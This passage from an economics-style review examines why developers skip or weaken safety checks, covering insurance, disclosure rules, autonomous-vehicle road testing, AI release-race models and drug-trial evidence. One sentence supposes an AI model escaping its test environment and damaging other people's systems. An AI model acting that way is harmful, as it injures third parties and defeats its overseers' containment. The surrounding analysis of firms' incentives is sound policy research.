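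Insurance can also weaken the incentive to find out whether an activity is dangerous. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model people who do not know this but can learn it for free. Those who stay uninformed can buy cover at a price based on the average risk, while those who investigate will find that their cover is either cheap or expensive. For a risk-averse person, the drawback of that gamble may outweigh the benefit of taking better precautions, so the private value of the information can be negative under both strict liability and negligence. This result depends on risk aversion, which fits a self-employed doctor better than a company with thousands of shareholders. Insurers can also raise premiums after a bad year, so insurance does not entirely remove the incentive to investigate.

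A developer is most likely to gain by skipping a check while others bear the harm when the harm could exceed the developer's assets, when victims can't trace it to a particular product, or when the law does not require the check.

**Customers, staff and investors do not penalise a skipped check.** When some companies have not tested their products, a company with a bad result can keep quiet, and customers can't tell it apart from one that has no result. Polinsky and Shavell use this to explain why an old argument in economics fails. The argument holds that customers should penalise silence if every company knows how safe its product is. The safest companies will publish their results, customers will think worse of the rest, and the safest of the rest will then publish too, until only the worst stay silent.

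In a simplified version of their model, 300 companies each sell a product that is equally likely to do its customer no harm or harm worth 4. If 200 companies test, about 100 get good results and publish them. That leaves about 100 silent companies with bad results and 100 that never tested, whose products do an average harm of 2. Customers who reason correctly will expect a harm of 3 from any silent company, so untested companies lose some sales, and companies with bad results lose fewer than they would if customers knew those results. If only 30 companies test, customers will expect a harm of about 2.1 from a silent company, barely above the average of 2. A company that skips a check therefore loses the fewest sales when most of its industry skips it too.

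This assumes that customers cannot find out which developers have tested. A developer that has to list the tests it ran cannot pretend in the same way that it ran none. The calculation also covers only harm to customers, who may not care about risks to anyone else.

Investors can sue a company for hiding bad news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get more information to investors. But a company that never ran a safety test has no result from it to hide, so it may have a defence. Staff usually know whether a test took place, and they can object or resign if it did not. This matters most where they are hard to replace, but those who own shares may also profit from an early release.

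### Reasons not to want the answer

A company may avoid a test because it would have to publish the result or act on it. In the example with 300 companies, suppose a company earns 144 if customers know its product is harmless, 100 if they expect a harm of 2, 81 if they expect a harm of 3, and 64 if they know it is harmful. These profits fit a version of Polinsky and Shavell's model in which demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

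When disclosure is voluntary and 200 companies test, a company that tests has an even chance of a good or bad result. It earns 144 if it publishes a good result and 81 if it hides a bad one. When disclosure is compulsory, it has to publish either result, so it still earns 144 from a good one but only 64 from a bad one. Customers then know that a company that publishes nothing has not tested, so they expect the average harm of 2 from it.

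| Disclosure rule | Profit without testing | Average profit with testing, before its cost | Most the company would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 81 | 112.5 | 31.5 |
| Compulsory | 100 | 104 | 4 |

If the test costs 10, the company will run it when disclosure is voluntary and skip it when disclosure is compulsory. Compulsory disclosure discourages testing because the company can no longer hide a bad result, and because customers no longer suspect a silent company of hiding one.

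Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that when testing is free, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical. A seller who stays silent when disclosure is voluntary has no good excuse, but one who is required to disclose can plausibly claim not to know the product's quality.

Even so, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on conditions too complicated to state simply. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure encourages too much information-gathering and that sellers should have to disclose. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure is useful because it leads companies to run more tests and so publish more good news. That is a weak argument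 for using it with safety checks, where the bad results matter most. More tests protect nobody if the company hides the bad results and sells the product anyway, though they could help if it privately fixes the faults it finds.

A duty to act on the result can discourage testing even more. In the example with harm to outsiders, suppose the check is free but the law makes the developer stop after a failure. Testing then lowers the developer's payoff from 60 to 42, so the developer would pay up to 18 to avoid it. Stanford's rule that free information can't hurt does not apply, because the law doesn't let the developer ignore the result.

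An obvious response is to require companies to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would not discourage testing if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate. In practice, regulators know too little to do this. US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A company could pass every required test without investigating the risk it is most worried about.

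Developers that choose their own tests can also limit what they learn. *Test Design* finds that pass/fail certification is likely to dominate when sellers decide what information a test provides. A pass does not show how far a product exceeded the standard, and if the standard is low, the developer may learn little that would oblige it to act.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Some tests can hurt people. A self-driving car may hit someone during a trial on a public road, and an AI model that gets out of its test environment may damage other people's systems. The value of such a test is the value of its result minus the harm from running it, so it can be right not to run the test.

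Morton and colleagues modelled this problem for a manufacturer that has to show its automated driving system is safe before selling it. Each quarter, the manufacturer decides how many tests to run, each a fixed distance of driving. After each round, it counts hazardous events, such as crashes or disengagements (when the system gives up control), and updates its estimate of how often they happen. Testing ends successfully when the manufacturer is, say, 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit that a regulator might set.

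The manufacturer receives a reward η for proving its product safe and incurs a penalty of 1 − η for every hazardous event on the way. The ratio η/(1 − η) therefore measures how many events it would accept in return for that proof. If the limit is one event per test, then by the model's formula a product with two events needs at least five tests in total to reach 95% confidence, while one with five needs ten. Each event therefore makes the remaining testing longer and suggests that further tests will do more harm.

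Morton and colleagues first considered a manufacturer that cares only about the coming quarter and whose product has so far exceeded the limit. Such a manufacturer should run more tests only if the reward is very large compared with the penalty:

| Confidence required | Smallest reward, as a multiple of the penalty for one event |
|---|---|
| 90% | 350 |
| 95% | 1,800 |
| 99% | 25,200 |

They thought it unrealistic that any manufacturer would care so little about hazardous events, especially deaths, and concluded that a manufacturer with a bad record should not try to prove its product safe all at once. That is convincing for deaths but less so for disengagements in which nobody gets hurt, since getting to market could easily be worth 1,800 of those to a manufacturer.

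The penalty in the model also includes only the harm that the manufacturer bears. Suppose that proving the product safe is worth 18 times the full harm of one crash, but the manufacturer bears only 1% of that harm. To the manufacturer, the reward is then worth 1,800 times the penalty, which is enough to justify more testing at the 95% level. When harm falls on others, developers can therefore run too few harmless checks and too many dangerous ones.

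A manufacturer that plans several quarters ahead has better reasons to continue after a bad start. Its record could be bad luck if it has run only a few tests, or it may expect its engineers to fix the faults. In one set of simulations, a manufacturer that valued future rewards as much as immediate ones was willing to test in 13% of the situations it could face, compared with 9% for one that halved their value each quarter. But it ran fewer tests at a time, averaging 2.2 rather than 3.2. Morton and colleagues stress that continuing with a record above the limit is rarely worthwhile. The best time to test heavily is when the record is good but still short.

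The paper's model leaves out the cost of the tests and assumes that testing covers all driving conditions evenly. Road testing is also a poor way to measure the rarest harms. The paper cites an estimate that human drivers in the US travel about 100 million miles between fatal crashes, while Waymo, which had driven more test miles than any other company, had covered just over four million.

Simulations and experience with similar products can reduce dangerous testing if they predict how the real product will behave. In the model, strong evidence that the event rate is half the limit reduces the number of road tests a manufacturer needs. Weak evidence that the rate is only slightly below the limit can increase that number, and evidence that the rate is above the limit always does. A product that does badly in simulation therefore needs the most road testing to prove it safe, and is also the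 one most likely to hurt someone during those tests. The manufacturer may do better to fix it first or abandon it. Forgoing the road tests counts as skipping a gate only if the manufacturer releases the product.

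## The cost of delay and the effect of competition

In the worked example, a check costs the developer 5 but takes no time. Real checks can delay a release for days or years, and the developer loses money while it waits. A developer may therefore do better without the check even if its probability estimates are correct and its product harms nobody else.

With the later probabilities corrected, the project was worth 37 with the check and 36 without it. If the delay reduces the payoff of 100 by L%, the project with the check is worth 37 − 0.56L, because the developer collects the payoff 56% of the time. This falls below 36 when L exceeds about 1.8. The limit is so low because the check added only 1 to the project's value before the delay was counted. If the check cost 2 instead of 5, it would be worth running until the delay reduced the payoff by about 7%.

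### Three costs of waiting

One cost of delay is discounting. At 11% a year, the rate Stasior and colleagues used for their hypothetical drug, a payoff loses 1.8% of its value in about nine weeks. If the delay also postpones the next stage's cost of 20, the developer can wait about twelve weeks.

A delay can also shorten the time a product is on sale if the date when sales end is fixed, for example by the expiry of a patent or the arrival of a better product. A product that would have sold evenly for ten years loses 1.8% of its sales if it is delayed by a little over nine weeks, but one that would have sold evenly for six months loses the same share if it is delayed by about three days. A one-week test could therefore be affordable for a drug but too expensive for an AI model that its developer expects to replace within the year.

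Finally, a delay may let a rival release first. Suppose the first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. A developer that would earn 100 by releasing first would then earn only about 43 by releasing second. The check no longer pays for itself if the delay adds just over three percentage points to the chance of coming second.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure to race into discounting, the risk of disaster that firms impose on each other, and the contest itself. The distinction matters because society does not bear all the costs that delay imposes on a developer. Buyers also lose when a useful product arrives late, but most of what a developer loses when a rival takes the lead goes to the rival. In the earlier example where outsiders bear the harm, the developer gained 23 by skipping the check. If running the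 check would also lose it the lead, it gains 55 by skipping, although most of the extra 32 is money the rival would otherwise have earned.

### How a preemption game works

The chance of losing the lead depends on when the rival releases, and the rival is also choosing when to release. Economists call this a preemption game. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies it to two companies building frontier AI models. The paper is a preprint marked "Preliminary and incomplete", and some of its results do not follow from its equations, but its main example shows clearly how the game works.

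Each firm's product improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) × market share

The first factor is discounting, and the second is the product's quality, which approaches 100%. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. If they release together, each gets half. The units of time are arbitrary.

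A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the wait. Suppose two firms both plan to release then. Each expects to earn 0.36, but either could release a moment earlier with almost the same product and earn 0.50. Its rival can see this and plans to release slightly earlier still. The firms keep undercutting each other in this way until leading is worth no more than following:

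| Time of first release | Quality at release | Payoff to the leader | Payoff to a follower that waits until 2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1.50 | 78% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 55% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.38 | 32% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Before time 0.38, a firm would rather let its rival release first, finish its own product and take 30% of the market. The first release therefore comes at 0.38, with a product about a third as good as it could be. Both firms would earn more if they could commit to waiting until 2.40, but neither can trust the other to wait.

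Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38. The payoffs do not support this, because firms that released together would earn 0.15 each, and either could earn 0.21 by holding back. The payoffs are more consistent with one firm releasing early and the other late.

Qi assumes that better products do less harm. When that harm is counted, the best release time for society is 2.64, not much later than a single firm would choose. Harm ten times as large moves that time only to about 3.3. In this example, competition causes most of the premature release, far more than the developer's indifference to outsiders. More competitors make the first release even earlier. With three firms, where the two followers split the remaining 30%, it comes at about 0.17.

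These results depend on quality and safety being the same thing and improving steadily with time. That may be reasonable for a product whose main danger is its bugs, but it fits frontier AI less well because further training can also give an AI system new dangerous abilities. The model behind these results also doesn't include a safety check, only time that a firm could have used for one.

Qi claims that compulsory release delays lower quality. In this version of the model, a firm announces that its product is finished, a regulator bars further changes to it, and the firm releases it after a fixed wait. Qi argues that firms respond by announcing earlier, so they release the product on the same date but with less development. A wait of 0.19 would cut quality at release from 32% to 17%.

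The equations in the paper's appendix do not produce this result. The wait reduces the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same proportion, so it does not change when leading becomes as good as following. The firms should still announce at 0.38 and release the same product 0.19 later. Qi also accepts that quality would improve if firms could keep working during the wait, and that a wait might be worthwhile if it helped screen out bad products.

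### When competition makes firms wait

In Qi's model, a firm learns nothing from its rival's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the case in which a firm can learn from it. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe, and each can release it in the first of two periods or wait. Release shows whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before the second period. A firm that waits can run a private test, which catches an unsafe product with some probability and never flags a safe one. The two products may have similar faults, so a firm can learn about its own product from its rival's release. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

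Suppose first that the test is perfect. A safe product earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs its developer 1, and 55% of products are unsafe. Releasing without the test then loses 0.10 on average in the first period. Because the test would show whether a product is safe, the firms would together earn the most by waiting for the result.

But a firm that releases first will have a larger share of the market later if both products prove safe. It will release early whatever its rival does if this advantage is worth more than 0.10. If the rival also releases early, the firms split the market and each loses only 0.05, so an advantage between 0.05 and 0.10 makes each firm want to do whatever the other does. In Choi and colleagues' formula, the advantage is the extra market share multiplied by the chance that both products are safe:

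| Leader's later market share | Products with unrelated risks | Products with identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.041: both wait | 0.090: both wait or both release |
| 80% | 0.061: both wait or both release | 0.135: both release |

Even a perfect, free test may therefore go unused. Choi and colleagues call the cases with two possible outcomes a race driven by fear of missing out, because each firm releases early only because it expects the other to.

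A weak test can have the opposite effect. Suppose the risks are identical, 60% of products are unsafe, the test catches 80% of those, and the leader keeps 70% of the market. If only one firm releases early, it earns 0.08 on average, while the firm that waits learns exactly how safe its own product is and earns 0.12. If both release early, they earn 0.10 each, and if both wait, they earn 0.092 each. Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases early, although their combined earnings would rise from 0.184 to 0.20 if one of them did.

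Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' combined profits. When an unsafe product does enough damage to society, and the two periods count equally, society is better off if neither firm releases early, so each firm's wish to let the other take the risk protects everyone else.

The two papers reach different results mainly because they differ on how much a firm can learn by waiting. A race is likely when the leader gains a lasting advantage and the other firm can learn little from a rival's release that it couldn't learn from its own test. Firms wait when their own tests are weak, their products share faults, and they can watch a rival's product in use. Choi and colleagues also assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which is not true of an AI model whose weights others have already downloaded.

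Competition is most likely to cause a premature release when the risk is real but not very high. In the version of their model where a firm's loss from an unsafe product equals its gain from a safe one, firms race at the lower end of the risks they study. As the risk rises, the firms start to wait for each other, and when it exceeds about 73%, neither would release early even if they cooperated.

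### The earlier race models

Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied the idea to AI, with teams choosing how careful to be instead of when to release. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises the model, a team's score depends on its capability and rises if it cuts safety. The team with the highest score wins, but if it has cut safety, there is a chance of disaster. Each cut puts pressure on the other teams to cut safety too.

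*Racing to the precipice* found that additional teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The result for additional teams agrees with Qi's and with work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a race with many rounds. In each round, a firm either follows safety precautions or ignores them and moves faster. The winner gets a large prize, but a winner that ignored safety may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, firms tend to copy whoever is doing better. If unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast, the result depends on the chance of disaster:

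- Above 78%, firms become safe without any outside pressure.
- Between 33% and 78%, firms would all be better off safe, but they drift towards ignoring safety.
- Below 33%, ignoring safety is better for the firms as a group.

The lower limit comes from comparing two unsafe firms with two safe ones. The unsafe pair gains from its speed if it keeps the prize more than 1/1.5, or 67%, of the time, which means the risk of disaster must be below 33%. The upper limit is much higher because an unsafe firm also beats any safe rival to the prize. Both limits are based only on the firms' own gains and losses. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, society would want precautions at risks well below 33%.

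Han and colleagues then let safe firms penalise unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. This also slows the firm that imposes the penalty. A penalty strong enough to stop the unsafe firm altogether makes safe development prevail throughout the middle range, even if the safe firm loses as much speed. Weaker penalties of this kind work in only part of the range. Very effective penalties also suppress unsafe development when the risk is below 33%, which counts as over-regulation in the model.

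Safe firms can instead reward each other, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. This works only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In one example from Han and colleagues, the recipient gains 3 in speed and the giver loses 1.5. By the model's formula, firms that give such rewards can displace unsafe ones once the risk is above about 44%, instead of 78%. Penalties usually work at least as well in the middle range, but rewards do not suppress development when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore favour penalties when the risk is known to be high and rewards when it is uncertain. That advice is weaker when outsiders bear the harm, because society then loses less from over-regulation than the firms do.

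### Can a leader afford more caution?

A firm that is well ahead seems to have time for a thorough check, and a simple version of Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. In this version, a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, where safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. Every team knows the others' capabilities, and a team that loses to a safe winner gets half the value of winning safely itself. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 can choose a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows full safety.

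The payoffs in Qi's paper suggest that a faster firm can wait longer to release, although Qi concludes that it releases earlier because its slower rival can't credibly threaten it. With equal firms, the first release came at 0.38. If the rival develops at half the leader's speed, it would rather follow than lead until about 0.62, so the leader can safely wait until just before then. A leader four times as fast can wait until about 0.91, which is still long before 2.40.

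A leader that has time for caution may still not use it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the firms restrain themselves, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The pause may therefore begin only after the leader has created some danger.

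The risk of disaster must also be high before the firms gain by slowing down. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that start level with safety research earn more if both race than if both keep to the safe pace, unless racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so a disaster that mainly hurt other people would give the firms even less reason to slow down.

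Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that a company so far ahead that it expects to have the market to itself still has some market incentive to develop responsibly, but probably less than it would with competitors, because its customers can't switch to another company.

Knowing more about rivals can improve or reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so a team that knows the gap between itself and its rivals can work out how much caution to give up to close it. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Firms in their model can respond to each other, and the longer a firm can conceal its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Openness is therefore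 more likely to help when firms can see a rival speeding up in time to respond.

In Choi and colleagues' model, an early lead is also worth more when firms' products have similar risks, because the products are then more likely to both be safe and the firms are more likely to compete for the same customers. But similar risks also make it more useful to watch a rival go first. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the quality of the firms' own tests.

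People playing a simplified race show some of the same behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, players were no safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

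In later exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. When both players had just played safe, players who were further ahead chose unsafe development less often, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to choose unsafe development slightly more often, so a lead may do little to discourage a player who is already taking risks.

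## Evidence from drug development

The models discussed so far predict that developers will skip or weaken a check when it costs them more than it returns. We can test this against real decisions in drug development, because companies and universities register their trials and publish many of the results. Drug developers have some choice about what evidence to gather before applying to the FDA, and they sometimes go straight from small early trials to phase 3.

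### Phase 3 without phase 2

A phase 2 trial is supposed to show whether a drug is promising enough to justify a large phase 3 trial. *Association of Industry and Academic Sponsorship With Negative Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Addeo, Weiss and Gyawali, 2019) examined whether a phase 2 trial of the same drug had preceded each of 67 failed phase 3 trials of cancer drugs. The phase 3 trials were published in five leading journals between January 2016 and June 2018 and had enrolled 64,600 patients.

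| Phase 2 evidence | Trials | Share of all 67 | Share of the 57 that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phase 2 trial found | 28 | 42% | 49% |
| Phase 2 met its main goal | 16 | 24% | 28% |
| Phase 2 missed its main goal | 8 | 12% | 14% |
| Phase 2 was inconclusive | 5 | 7% | 9% |
| Not applicable | 10 | 15% | – |

In the ten trials marked "not applicable", the drug was already approved for later treatment or more advanced disease, and the new trial tested it at an earlier stage. Addeo and colleagues' main figures are 42% with no phase 2 trial (out of all 67 trials), and 28% with a positive one and 14% with a negative one (both out of 57). The three percentages therefore cannot be added together.

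These figures can't show how often trials fail when sponsors skip phase 2, because every trial in the sample failed. Suppose there were also 57 successful trials, and 28 of those had also skipped phase 2. The failure rate would then be 50% with or without phase 2. If only 10 of the successful trials had skipped it, the failure rate would be 74% without phase 2 and 38% with it. If 40 had skipped it, the failure rate would be 41% without phase 2 and 63% with it, and skipping would look like the better choice.

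In this sample of failed trials, companies were no more likely than academic groups to go ahead without good phase 2 evidence. Companies sponsored 42 of the trials and academic groups 25, and Addeo and colleagues found no association between the type of sponsor and either a missing phase 2 trial or a poor phase 2 result (p > 0.99 for both). A modest difference might not show up in a sample of 57, and most cancer trials involve both companies and academics, whoever the official sponsor is. Still, academic groups do not usually profit from a drug's sales, so the desire for profit can't be the whole explanation.

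The eight trials that followed a failed phase 2 give some idea of the other reasons. Academic groups ran three of them. In two of these, the researchers thought the drug might work in patients whose tumours had a particular biological marker, so they limited phase 3 to those patients. Companies ran the other five, and in four of those the drug had come from a small company through a purchase or a licence.

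Addeo and colleagues suggest that milestone payments may have influenced these decisions. A small company that sells or licenses a drug often receives a payment when the drug reaches the next phase, so it gains from the start of phase 3 even if the trial later fails. But the buyer usually decides whether to run the trial, and it has to make the payment. Addeo and colleagues also hypothesized that a buyer might run phase 3 to recover what it had paid for the drug. The buyer can't get that money back by stopping, so it should ignore it when deciding, but people often find this hard. Five trials is also a tiny sample, and four out of five means little unless we know how many of the other 37 company trials involved a drug from a small company.

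Another hypothesis is that a company can profit from testing drugs that probably don't work, because an occasional lucky result pays for the failures. A useless drug commonly has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a phase 3 trial. Addeo and colleagues cite an average cost of $22.1 million for a phase 3 cancer trial, so a company relying on luck alone would need to earn about $884 million from an approval to break even. At a cost of $100 million, which is typical for a large trial in newly treated advanced cancer, it would need $4 billion. Few drugs would justify that risk. But if the drug has a 10% chance of success, the company needs only $221 million or $1 billion, so weak evidence can justify a trial when the market is large. Parke and colleagues' simulations favoured "reckless" programmes for the same reason.

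The failed trials did not shorten patients' lives overall. In the 59 trials with usable data, the death rate on the experimental treatment was 0.99 times the rate on the comparison treatment, and this ratio did not differ according to the phase 2 evidence. Addeo and colleagues report that in the 27 trials where the ratio was above 1, the combined ratio was 1.11. This is weak evidence of harm, because selecting trials with ratios above 1 guarantees a combined ratio above 1. The clearer harm is that patients spent time on treatments with little prospect of helping them. Only about 3% of US cancer patients take part in trials, so a poorly justified trial also leaves fewer volunteers for better ones.

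### When skipping phase 2 is reasonable

In cancer research, going without a proper phase 2 trial is common and often deliberate. *From bench to bedside, 2-in-1 design expedites phase 2/3 oncology drug development* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes the usual practice. After finding a dose, a company tests the drug in several small groups of patients, each with a different type of tumour, without a comparison group. It then takes the most promising tumour types straight to phase 3. This saves time, but Chen and Zhang call it "extremely risky" and say that it has led to several high-profile failures. Standard treatments have improved greatly in the past decade, so a drug that shrinks some tumours may still be no better than what patients would otherwise receive. Chen, a statistician at the drug company Merck, helped to invent the alternative that the article recommends, but someone who works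 in the industry has little obvious reason to exaggerate how often it skips phase 2.

In *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure*, Mann, Felker and colleagues (2025) accept that a developer can go directly to phase 3 when it already knows a drug's dose and safety. Their example is PARADIGM-HF, a trial of the combination drug sacubitril/valsartan, whose dose and safety researchers knew from trials in people with high blood pressure. The developer already had most of the information that a phase 2 trial would have supplied, so running one would have been less useful. Such a trial fits the earlier definition of a redundant check, provided that the evidence from high blood pressure carries over to heart failure.

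Phase 2 results can also mislead in either direction. In an early trial of serelaxin, a drug for acute heart failure, patients breathed more easily and had fewer cardiovascular deaths and hospital readmissions. In a second trial, of 1,161 patients, there were fewer deaths after 180 days but no significant effect on readmissions. In a third, of about 6,800 patients, the drug failed to meet its main goals and did not reduce deaths. Vericiguat, another heart drug, missed its main goal in phase 2, but the company continued because higher doses seemed more effective, and phase 3 found a small reduction in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. An outsider who saw only the phase 2 result could have called the decision to continue an abuse of the phase 2 gate.

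Mann and colleagues conclude that a phase 2 programme succeeds if it lets the developer make an informed decision about phase 3, whether or not the drug goes forward. This standard is close to the value-of-information rule, and it is a reason to be suspicious of developers who always continue. They also describe two pressures to continue that are unrelated to the evidence. People dislike abandoning a project after years of work, and a company that stops will never find out whether the drug would have succeeded.

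### Delays in merged trials

A merged phase 2 and 3 trial can keep its decision point by pausing recruitment after the phase 2 patients enroll, until there are enough results from them to decide whether to continue. Hu, Freidlin and Korn (2024), in *Accrual Suspensions in Seamless Phase II/III Trials*, reviewed 22 merged trials run by NRG Oncology, a publicly funded US research network, and its predecessors. Of the eight trials with published results that measured the time until patients' disease progressed, seven had planned for a pause.

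All seven pauses lasted 3 to 20 months longer than planned, with a median overrun of 15 months. This is usually because researchers wait for a fixed number of patients to get worse or die, which takes longer than they expected. A delay can therefore mean that patients are doing better than expected, though it still adds to the cost of the trial.

The pauses were useful. Four of the seven trials ended at the decision point. In one, a brain cancer trial, recruitment paused after 159 patients and the decision came 11 months later. Hu and colleagues estimate that without the pause, about 73 more patients would have joined a trial of a treatment that was not working. The other three trials continued to phase 3 and failed. Their rules for continuing were lenient, as is normal in phase 2, but three trials are too few to show that they were too lenient.

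Hu and colleagues recommend setting a latest date for the decision, which they call a backstop. If the planned number of events has not occurred by then, the researchers decide using the results they have. They worked out what this might have done in two trials, using assumed numbers of events:

| | Breast cancer trial | Lung cancer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Planned pause | 12 months | 7 months |
| Actual pause | 32 months | 22 months |
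| Backstop | 18 months | 12 months |
| Time saved | 14 months | 10 months |
| Chance of continuing if the treatment works as well as hoped | 86% instead of 93% | 93% instead of 95% |
| Chance of continuing if the treatment is useless | 22% instead of 15% | 17% instead of 15% |

This is unusually clear evidence of how shortening a check affects its accuracy. In the lung cancer trial, the researchers could have saved ten months with very little loss of accuracy. In the breast cancer trial, they would have saved 14 months, but a useless treatment would have been about 50% more likely to pass. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how many patients would join phase 3 and what other options they would have. The organisers were not racing to sell a product, so the delays show that waiting for evidence can be slow even when nobody has a commercial motive to exaggerate the delay.

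Another obstacle is that companies fear stopping a good drug by mistake. They often include a point in phase 3 at which they can stop a hopeless trial, but this fear leads them to set the standard too low and check too late. Chen and Zhang's preferred design, called "2-in-1", addresses this by letting a company analyse the phase 2 results as a complete trial even if the drug misses the standard for expanding to phase 3. If those results are good, the company can use them to support its next step. Stopping the expansion is then less final, so the company has less reason to set a standard that almost any drug would meet. Chen and Zhang advise using the design only when phase 2 has no more than one critical question to settle, such as the dose.

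### Companies with only one drug

Comparing companies that face different incentives is a better test than looking at failed trials. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compares mature companies, which had products on sale and many drugs in development, with early-stage companies, which had no product and often only one or two drugs in trials. The sample was 235 cancer drugs that entered phase 1 between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies.

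Their theory concerns what managers lose when a drug fails. A manager continues to phase 2 if

p × X − I + b ≥ A

where p is the chance that phase 2 succeeds, X is the payoff if it does, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the drug is worth if the company stops. The remaining term, b, is the manager's private benefit from continuing, such as keeping a job that depends on this drug. Suppose X is 100, I is 20 and A is zero. The shareholders would want to continue only if the chance of success were at least 20%. With a private benefit of 10, the manager would continue at 10%. A drug with a 12% chance would therefore go forward even though it loses the company 8 on average.

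Senior managers in a mature company choose among many drugs and have little reason to protect any one of them. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected early-stage companies to move more drugs from phase 1 to phase 2 than mature ones, and to get worse results there. They expected both effects to be stronger in companies with plenty of cash, because a company without cash has to persuade outside investors to pay for the trial.

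| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from phase 1 to phase 2 within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase 2 patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs that then moved to phase 3 within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Of the drugs that entered phase 2 within two years, 28.6% of those from mature companies eventually won FDA approval, compared with 8.5% of those from early-stage companies. Early-stage companies with little cash were only slightly more likely than mature ones to continue after phase 1.

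Early-stage companies' drugs were more likely to advance from phase 1 to phase 2, so an analyst using risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV) would value them more highly. The later results suggest that these companies advanced a larger share of their drugs because they applied a lower standard. About 16% of mature companies' drugs that entered phase 1 reached phase 3 within these time limits, compared with 8% of early-stage companies' drugs, so the additional phase 2 trials did not produce additional candidates for phase 3.

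Worse drugs could explain the early-stage companies' poor phase 2 results, but a company applying the same standard to worse drugs should continue with fewer of them, not more. Guedj and Scharfstein also found little sign that these companies were gambling on drugs with bigger payoffs. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and adjusting for novelty and market size hardly changed the results. The early-stage companies' drugs also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year on the market against $204 million for the other group's, although only seven of the early-stage companies' drugs reached the market.

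Optimism is harder to rule out. Guedj and Scharfstein accept that b could measure how much managers overestimate their drug rather than how much they personally gain from it. A manager who sincerely believes in a weak drug would make the same decision as one who is protecting a job. The tumour results are also less certain than the progression rates. Among phase 2 trials that began within two years, the gap in tumour response was 4.4 percentage points before adjusting for other factors and was not statistically significant.

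Having a larger partner did not seem to help. Almost two-thirds of the early-stage companies' drugs were in an alliance with another company, typically one that paid for trials in return for the right to sell the drug. Those drugs progressed at about the same rate as the rest. Partners had reason to insist on better evidence, but they may also have been reluctant to write off their investment.

*A breath of fresh air* (2009) gives a more favourable picture of small companies. It covers more than 3,000 drug projects and accounts for companies choosing which ones to pursue. Older biotech companies selected drugs much as established drug companies did, and drugs licensed before human trials succeeded as often as those developed in-house. These findings make it less likely that buying a drug from a small company is a warning sign in itself. They are compatible with Guedj and Scharfstein's result,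 which concerns young companies with few alternatives, and they do not rule out problems with drugs that change hands later in development.

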